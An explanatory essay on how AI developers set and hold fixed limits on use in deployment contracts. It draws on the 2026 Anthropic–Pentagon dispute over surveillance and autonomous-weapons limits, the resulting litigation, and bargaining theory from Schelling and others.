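# Fixed red lines in AI deployment agreements: how developers set and hold limits on use under pressure

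## What is a fixed red line in an AI deployment agreement?

Companies that train large AI models mostly sell access to them under contract, and the contract usually includes a usage policy listing what users may not do with the model. Most of these restrictions are ordinary business terms that the company can revise or waive. A few companies also declare certain uses off limits no matter what a customer offers or threatens. These limits are called red lines.

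The term reached the news in 2026, when Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits from its dealings with the US Department of Defense, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. (The department, also called the Pentagon, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The government blacklisted the company in response. A California court ruled against one of the two legal grounds for the blacklisting in August, and a federal appeals court upheld the other, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

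A red line is a limit on use that the developer says it will not give up for money or under threat. The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, whether or not it runs the model on its own systems.

This definition depends on what the developer says, so a limit can qualify as a red line even if the company abandons it a month later. The limit has to be firm against payment and threats, but the developer can still change it in response to evidence. Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably, a reason that a better model would weaken. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took a similar position in the principles it released with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It lists uses that it will not support "regardless of the partner", but bases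 the list on its current understanding of the technology and allows for later changes. If a developer changes a red line during a negotiation, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is responding to evidence or to pressure.

Developers also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five banned illegal activity, incitement to violence and harm to children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category of terms against developing weapons, or against surveillance and criminal justice uses.

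### Limits that are really defaults

A default is a starting setting that the customer can change or have changed on request. OpenAI (2025) distinguishes defaults from fixed rules in detail in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version, which OpenAI revised the following August (*Model Release Notes*, 2026), gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. No instruction to the model can override a "root" rule, and only OpenAI can set or change a "system" rule. Below these are instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, asking the model to talk like a pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the top two levels as "hard rules" and most of what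 lies below them as defaults. A hard rule prevents the model from helping with a bomb, for instance, but a user can generally get it to insult him in jest.

A hard rule is not a red line, because it binds users and business customers but OpenAI can rewrite it. The ranking also doesn't determine how OpenAI would respond to a large customer who wanted a model trained differently. The Model Spec addresses that with a separate list of "red-line principles", which OpenAI commits to across all deployments. For example, OpenAI's models should never facilitate mass surveillance or the creation of weapons of mass destruction. A second list, on matters such as openness about the rules behind the model's behaviour, applies only to OpenAI's own consumer products, and business customers can depart from it within the usage policy.

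Many limits that look absolute to an ordinary user are defaults that the developer can change for approved users or uses. Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, which has had two access tiers since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). An October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", so OpenAI could still permit those uses.

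The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into a default of this kind in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency was dissatisfied with the fix, but the government still cited the episode repeatedly in its briefs against Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington also gave weight to refusals that Anthropic had later resolved, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Mistaking a default for a red line can therefore hurt the supplier's case in court.

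### Limits that are open to bargaining

Other limits hold until an important enough customer asks to have them removed. A policy's wording is a poor guide to which limits these are. The "Universal Usage Standards" in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective 12 November 2026, apply to all users and all use cases. They include bans on designing weapons and tracking people without their consent. But the policy also allows Anthropic to tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

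In one example of such tailoring, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows selected agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but keeps the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The criteria include the agency's legal authorities, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much democratic oversight it is under. According to the District Court, by January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

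The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, even though it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million and being blacklisted. This negotiation is better evidence of which restrictions were red lines than any policy heading. The two that Anthropic kept meet the definition of a red line, and the ones it gave up were bargaining terms.

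Whether Anthropic offered to allow exceptions to its red lines is disputed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, declared in the litigation that Anthropic's leadership had proposed a procedure at a meeting in December 2025 under which the Pentagon would telephone the company in real time for authorisation to cross one of them. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is right, that limit was closer to a ban subject to approval than to a fixed line, and the Pentagon had some reason to ask who would answer its calls.

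OpenAI's public terms show the same gap between wording and practice. In July 2026 the policy tracker ConductAtlas recorded a clause that bars using OpenAI's services to develop, procure or use weapons, including conventional ones, and described it as an absolute prohibition (*Prohibition on Weapons Development Including CBRNE*, 2026). But the national security principles OpenAI published that month expressly leave room for offensive military operations. To know a developer's red lines, a reader has to look at what it refuses to its largest customers.

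A developer can also change a rule for everyone at once, without any customer bargaining for it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes how the company narrowed a blanket restriction on political content after users complained that it hindered policy research and civic education. Anthropic revised the rule on its merits and lost no credibility, because it had never presented the restriction as a red line.

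### Who signs what with whom

In the simplest case, the developer and the deployer sign one agreement. Government and corporate deployments usually involve more parties. The developer signs with a cloud company or another platform that offers the model to its own customers. A prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract, may get the model from that platform or directly from the developer and build it into a larger system. The agency signs with the prime contractor, and the analyst or officer who uses the model signs nothing with the developer.

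Claude reached the Pentagon largely this way. The department had used Claude Gov, the version made for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025, and it was those partners who agreed to the special usage policy. Michael complained in a memorandum that Anthropic had questioned a use allowed under the terms of its "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Anthropic had also signed directly with the Pentagon, in the July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million.

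A contract generally binds only the parties who sign it. To bind everyone in a chain of contractors, a limit needs a flow-down clause, a term that each contractor must repeat in its own contracts. Commercial customers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including the users of other companies' products. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) notes that a company with a Claude-based chatbot may have to answer for what its users type, and advises checking that the company's own terms cover such conduct.

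A dispute over a red line can also harm companies elsewhere in the contracting chain that had no part in it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that federal contractors and subcontractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption while the surviving blacklisting stands.

### Four forms of deployment

How much a developer can do about a breach depends largely on where the model runs. The four common arrangements are listed here from most to least developer control.

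| Form | Who runs the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | The developer, on systems it controls | Monitor use, block outputs, suspend accounts |
| Cloud-hosted | A third-party cloud company | Whatever its agreement with the cloud company allows |
| Closed network | The customer or its contractor, cut off from outside | Supply the model and offer a replacement |
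| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the published parameters | Enforce a licence in court, if it can find the user |

Anthropic's standard service belongs in the first row because its staff can warn, throttle or cut off a user they suspect of a violation. The boundary between the second row and its neighbours is blurred. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI still runs its own safeguards. The company ruled out installation on "edge" devices (hardware in the field) because they could power autonomous weapons. Under this arrangement, OpenAI has nearly as much control as a developer has on its own servers.

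Claude Gov came through partner platforms, but for Anthropic it worked like a closed network. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in the system scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no way to check whether the Pentagon respected its two limits. The same lack of access helped the company in the District Court, which relied on it in rejecting the claim that Anthropic might sabotage the system. A supplier that could enforce its red lines remotely would look more dangerous to a military customer.

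### Where the pressure comes from

The most common source of pressure is a customer who wants broader terms of use and can buy from another developer. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February 2026 that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A private bank or hospital could apply the same pressure.

A state that is both buyer and regulator can go much further than a private customer, which cannot punish a refusal across the supplier's whole business or override it by law. At that meeting Hegseth also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain procurements on security grounds. He said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

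A hostile party, such as a criminal group or an adversary state, may never negotiate. Anthropic's policy covers people who open new accounts after a ban, spread one operation over many accounts, pay with stolen cards, or try to bypass the model's safeguards with prompts. Some hostile parties, such as extortionists, make open demands, and the developer has to decide whether to answer.

### Three means and three tests

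Developers can hold a red line by contractual, technical and reputational means. Contractual means are written promises by the deployer, backed by remedies such as termination. Technical means include the model's training, the choice of where it runs, and classifiers, which are separate models that score inputs or outputs and can flag or block them. In a reply that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) distinguished these first two kinds as "policy-level restrictions" and "model-level safeguards". Reputational means rely on publicity, because a developer that has stated its line in public loses trust if it retreats, and a deployer that crosses the line risks exposure.

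The same three questions apply to each of these. Does it prevent the forbidden use? Does it reveal the use to someone who can act on it? Or does it only impose consequences afterwards?

OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement includes ways to prevent, detect and penalise violations. Keeping the model off edge devices is meant to prevent its use in fully autonomous weapons. Classifiers and security-cleared OpenAI staff are meant to reveal violations, and the right to terminate the agreement serves as a penalty. This is the company's own description, and the safeguards depend on OpenAI's classifiers being able to recognise a forbidden use.

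Anthropic's two limits on Claude Gov were weaker. The District Court called them a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic could not enforce technologically. They did not block prohibited uses or alert Anthropic to them, and a breach could have consequences only if the company learned of it from someone else. Asking others how Claude was used also carried a risk. An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael's memorandum listed the question among the reasons for treating the company as a security risk, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

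## What happened when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude?

When the Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's terms already included the two limits it later refused to drop. American defence and intelligence agencies adopted the model in 2024 (in November, according to DW) through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the military. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that this version had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

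At first, nobody in the government seems to have treated those limits as a danger. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. The Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026.

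The agreement, worth up to $200 million, dates from this friendly period. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to several leading AI companies. In its own announcement, Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" among the reasons Claude suited sensitive national security work, so the Pentagon knew it was buying from a company that set limits.

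The contracts were not public until The Intercept, a news site, sued for them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents covering Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended applications ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic had agreed to military work in general and later objected to particular uses of the model.

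### The demand of autumn 2025

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, became under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025 and took over the Pentagon's AI work that August. He then read the existing contracts. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he accused the Biden administration officials who signed the first Anthropic deals of not paying attention. Some of the contracts dated from that administration, but the Trump administration made the July 2025 agreement.

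Michael objected to the idea of supplier limits as much as to their wording. He argued in a podcast interview, reported in NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, that when the military buys a plane, the manufacturer has no say in where it flies. He also worried about dependence. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that defence leaders were shocked to realise how much they relied on Anthropic and what losing access would mean.

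The Pentagon made the demand during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for staff. Officials wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with an "all lawful uses" clause that would also have covered the department's contractors and subcontractors. The court dated the demand to the autumn of 2025. Anthropic later dated it to September in its petition to the appeals court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

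While Anthropic insisted on its two limits, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil without it in December, using Google's Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. Anthropic's existing deployment on classified systems continued while the two sides negotiated.

### The missile question

In early December Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, a use that the ban on autonomous weapons might seem to forbid. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei told him to check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources who knew the company's side said it had offered to exempt missile defence from the ban. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's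 version "patently false" and said every draft of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence.

Michael later gave his version in a court declaration, dating the meeting to 4 December. He described a spoken remark, while Anthropic pointed to its written drafts. Both accounts could be partly right if Amodei improvised an answer that the drafts then improved on. Either way, Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence, so the government had the company's assurance on that point before it acted.

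Missile defence mattered to Michael because he saw it as the first of many such cases. In March he told the "All-In" podcast that the dispute grew out of a debate about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put American weapons in space. According to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), he argued that the military might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese missile, and that a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye. He said an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space against an object that was attacking. He made the same argument for a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping.

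These defensive examples are the easiest for the Pentagon to argue. An exemption for missile defence would cover the first, and a similar one could cover the second. But Michael also wanted a partner for armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles, where the targets may be people. He said the military was drawing up procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk. A missile exemption would not have given him what he said he needed, a supplier who would not "wig out in the middle".

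### The January memorandum and the emails

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the demand into department policy. In a section of his AI strategy memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that they had 180 days to do it, so the deadline would have fallen in early July. ASIS International treats the memorandum as the start of the clash, but the court record shows that the Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic months earlier. After the memorandum, however, an exception for one supplier would contradict a written order from the secretary.

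Meanwhile, Michael and Amodei argued the question by email from 4 December to 4 March, and their correspondence included draft contract terms. The emails became public at the end of June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concluded from them that the dispute was about who decides how the US military uses the most advanced AI.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond what Claude could do reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In an email of 15 January he said that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

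His case against mass surveillance relied less on reliability, though he did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. His main point was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In his public statement of 26 February, as Fortune (2026) reported, he gave the example of combining location records, browsing history and social contacts, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any citizen's life. Unlike the reliability objection to autonomous weapons, this objection would not weaken as Claude improved, because a more capable model makes such surveillance easier.

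Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted AI for unlawful purposes, The Free Press Journal reported. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. These assurances don't address Amodei's argument, because he was worried about surveillance that the law would permit. The Pentagon objected to a company forbidding something that Congress had not.

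The private exchanges stayed polite, and the court called them respectful, but the public ones were less so. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that his department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On 15 February Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior official saying the department was considering ending the relationship. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow all lawful uses, including weapons development and battlefield operations. That night Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent had been lost in the exchange of legal language, according to an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic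 and Dario Amodei* (2026).

An exchange about the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, made matters worse. Albergotti reported that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the raid, and that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. This is probably the inquiry that Michael held against the company in his memorandum, although the court papers name neither the raid nor the vendor.

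### Two opposed threats

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the model was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". That was more than four months before the deadline in his memorandum.

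Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, it would immediately be designated a supply chain risk and shut out of work with the department, its partners and any other agency. The alternative was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence needs. The Pentagon would use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and override the two limits. A senior official told Albergotti that the plan was to do both.

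The threat to exclude Anthropic makes sense if its product is too dangerous to have in military systems, but the threat to compel it makes sense only if the military can't do without that product. The court took the threat of compulsion as evidence that officials did not really believe the product was too dangerous. The Pentagon's position is easier to follow if its main concern was dependence, because a customer can badly need a product and still distrust the company behind it. Michael later argued along those lines, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. But Hegseth did not raise that fear at the meeting, and Anthropic had no access to the deployed model that would have let it do either.

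As a bargaining tactic, the two threats left Anthropic with little to gain from holding out. Under one, it would lose government business, and under the other, it would be forced to drop the limits anyway. But if the government had forced Anthropic to drop them, that would have changed who was responsible, since Anthropic would have been obeying an order.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He stressed how much military work Anthropic already did, including intelligence analysis, and said it had been the first company to put a frontier AI model on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation but could not "in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon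 wanted. Michael responded on X, calling Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex" who wanted to control the military personally. He said the department would always obey the law but would not bend to one company's whims.

### From the directives to the "very close" email

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, but that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon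 for up to six months.

The government had chosen to exclude Anthropic, but it also used some compulsion. Civilian agencies acted within days. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no military role, both stopped using Anthropic's products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the directives.

Afterwards, Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, which the court found to contain the government's entire rationale. He wrote that the company's terms would restrict the Pentagon more than the law did, that it had sought a role in approving operations, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. The next day, Anthropic received notice of two designations, one under Section 3252, a defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252), and the other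 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713).

Neither went as far as Hegseth's post. The government described the Section 3252 designation as keeping Anthropic out of procurements for national security systems. Amodei noted the difference in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published on 5 March. He wrote that the designation covered customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

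Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the determination. The next morning, 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." He attached new language and said he was running out of time. The court found this hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk. The government's lawyers argued that Michael would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if the government had been punishing the company for them. The email is also consistent with the designation being partly a way to get Anthropic to sign. In any case, Michael, who wrote the risk assessment, was willing to keep buying from Anthropic if it agreed to the right terms.

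On 4 March, The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" and said the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump. Government lawyers later cited the memo in court, although Hegseth had signed the determination the day before the memo was published. Anthropic and the Pentagon never signed a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

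### Removing Claude during a war

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors. The war with Iran had just begun, and the military was using classified systems that included Claude to fight it. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, notes that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in operations there after the talks collapsed. The military was therefore relying in wartime on a supplier it had formally labelled a risk. The government could argue that an abrupt withdrawal would have been more dangerous than continued use, and Hegseth had allowed for a transition from the start.

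The courts complicated the removal but did not stop it. On 26 March the District Court suspended the directives and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the FASCSA designation.

Replacing Claude took longer than the planned 180 days, which ran out on 1 September. Nine days later, Michael confirmed that 90% of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, the Pentagon was saying it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for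 analysing military data.

*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that Claude had "already been replaced", without any effect on operations. Palantir had an interest in reassuring government customers, its largest group, and no outside body has measured the effect of the switch. Still, if the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, Anthropic's refusal denied it the two forbidden uses from only one supplier. Michael has named OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, as companies willing to work under the department's standard terms.

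Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic on a different model. In April the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA began deploying it, according to news reports in the court record. That month Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together on the model. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the government was handling across agencies. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out "war activities" and "supply chain activities" but did not say that all use had ended, which leaves room for such work.

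The two lawsuits had opposite outcomes. In August the District Court ruled the Section 3252 designation and the broader directives unlawful, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

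The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the full court takes the case, defence contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

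### Which uses did Anthropic's terms forbid?

In the same CNBC interview, Michael described a broader refusal by Anthropic. He said the company's terms also bar "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that a department whose suppliers make weapons can't rely on such a product. If the dispute was over these broader terms, Anthropic's claim to have held out over two narrow limits is misleading.

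Michael didn't say which document he meant, but he had used one of the phrases before. In the podcast interview reported by NDTV Profit, he recalled reading "You can't use AI for battlefield management" in the Anthropic contract when he first examined the contracts in 2025. The ban on designing weapons is in Anthropic's published usage policy. His remark is probably accurate about older or more general terms, but it doesn't describe the restrictions on which the talks broke down, because Anthropic had by then agreed to drop all but two. The D.C. Circuit majority, which ruled for the Pentagon, also said the refusal was over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

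Michael has a better argument about contractors. Anthropic's concessions never took effect because they were part of a deal that neither side signed, so a weapons manufacturer that buys the ordinary commercial version of Claude still has to accept the ban on designing weapons. The Pentagon's proposed clause covered contractors and subcontractors, so an agreement would probably have solved this problem for their military work.

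Much of warfare also falls outside the two limits. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about the wartime strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International has described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch has called for a war crimes investigation. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that if it had, the use would not have violated the company's red lines.

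His answer follows from the wording of Anthropic's limit, which concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The limit doesn't cover a model that helps people choose targets, even if they choose badly. If Amnesty is right about the law, the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would not permit the Minab strike, but the strike would still cross neither of Anthropic's two limits.

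## Why would a developer bind itself instead of deciding case by case?

The argument for fixed red lines is that customers have much less reason to press a developer when they are sure it won't give way than when they think it might. In binding itself, the developer gives up the freedom to judge each use as a customer proposes it, which would let it approve the harmless ones, refuse the rest, and never have to defend a limit that blocks a harmless use.

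A commitment is credible when others believe it because its maker would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he really is unwilling to pay it. If the seller knows about the bet, she can take $16,000 or keep the house.

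The seller can get around the bet by finding the third person and offering a small sum to cancel it. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to someone else, which helps if that person is harder to reach or has less reason to give in.

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that after first having this idea, he spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it at work.

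### A worked example

Suppose a developer offers a model with one limit on its use, and a customer wants the model without the limit. The numbers in this example are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

| Outcome | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sale with the limit | 100 | 80 |
| Sale without the limit | −50 | 120 |
| Customer buys from a rival | 0 | 70 |
| Customer buys from a rival and penalises the developer | −200 | 40 |

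The developer loses 50 on an unrestricted sale because the harm outweighs the price. The customer's 40 in the last row is the 70 it gets from the rival minus the 30 it loses by imposing the penalty.

The customer threatens to buy from the rival and have the developer penalised unless the developer drops the limit. If the developer refuses, the customer gets 80 by accepting the limit, 70 by leaving, or 40 by leaving and having the developer penalised. It does best by accepting the limit, so its threat is not credible in a single deal. A developer that knows these payoffs refuses and earns 100 without needing a red line.

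The threat of losing the sale would not make the developer give in even if it believed the customer, because 0 is better than −50, but a believable threat of the penalty would, because −50 is better than −200. The customer's best tactic is therefore to make the penalty believable by binding itself first, for example with a public order that its officials would be embarrassed to withdraw. If the developer then gives in, the customer gets 120 instead of 80. If the developer refuses, the customer has to carry out the threat and gets 40. Since the customer stands to gain or lose 40, binding itself is worthwhile only if it thinks the developer is more likely than not to give in.

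A known commitment lowers the customer's estimate of the chance that the developer will concede. If the customer puts that chance below one half, it does better to accept the limit than to bind itself to a penalty, so the red line doesn't have to be unbreakable to work. A developer that decides case by case gives customers little reason to put the chance that low, especially if it has made exceptions before.

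A developer's declaration of firmness can also discourage a threat only if it comes before the customer has bound itself to carrying the threat out. Schelling remarks that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the other side has already committed itself to the threat.

A developer gains the most from commitment when it is privately tempted to concede. If the −50 were +20, the developer would make money on the unrestricted sale and would rather concede than lose the customer. The customer could then win just by making a believable threat to leave. A developer in this position would also have the hardest time convincing anyone that it had bound itself.

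### When the customer can go elsewhere

If the rival catches up and sells without the limit, its product is worth 110 to the customer instead of 70. The customer compares 80 with 110 and leaves. The developer gets 0, and the use it wanted to prevent goes ahead on the rival's model.

No amount of commitment changes this result. The red line worked in the first version because it removed the customer's hope of a concession, and the customer no longer needs one. The customer switches once the rival's product is worth more than 80, the value of the developer's product with the limit attached. A developer can raise that threshold by making a better model or by narrowing its limit so that customers lose less.

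The limit still keeps the developer out of the forbidden use, which leaves it with 0 instead of −50. That is enough if the developer objects to taking part, but if it wants to stop the use from happening, it needs its competitors or the law to impose the same limit.

When the rival's offer is worth 110 to the customer, threatening to penalise the developer is also a bad bet. The customer gets 120 if the threat works, 80 if it fails and 110 if it leaves quietly, so the threat makes sense only if it thinks the chance of a concession is above three in four. A customer with a good alternative should therefore leave quietly. If it penalises the developer on its way out, it is probably trying to influence someone else.

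### Punishing one supplier to deter others

Economists first studied this problem using shops. Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store that faces local challengers in one town after another. In each town, the store can share the market or fight a price war that costs both sides money. Fighting the early challengers seems like the obvious way to scare off the later ones.

Selten showed that the store's threat to fight challengers fails, by reasoning backward from the last town. There the store has no later challengers to deter, so it shares the market. The last challenger knows this and enters regardless of what happened before, so fighting in the second-last town achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

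Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the threat can work if challengers think there is a small chance that the store actually likes fighting. A store that doesn't like it then has a reason to pretend, because the first time it gives in, everyone learns that it was pretending. Each challenger stays out if it thinks the chance that the store likes fighting is above *b*ⁿ, where *b* is what the challenger gains if the store gives in (between 0 and 1) and *n* is the number of challengers left, including itself. If *b* is one half and the initial chance is one in ten, challengers stay out until only three are left. With the same *b*, a chance of one in a thousand is enough if more than ten are left.

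Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion for a store that certainly loses money by fighting, as long as challengers suspect it might be following a fixed rule. They also found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner expects to use it. The store can deter a challenger without driving it out of business, by pushing the challenger's return below what it could earn elsewhere, so a challenger with good opportunities in other markets is easier to deter.

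A large customer with many suppliers is in the store's position, and a supplier that sets limits is in the challenger's. In the numerical example with the rival at 70, penalising the developer leaves the customer 40 worse off than accepting the limit. The customer gains 40, the difference between 120 and 80, each time a later supplier drops a limit it would otherwise have kept. Punishment is therefore worthwhile if the customer expects it to change more than one later deal. With five other suppliers, the customer needs a better than one-in-five chance of swaying each.

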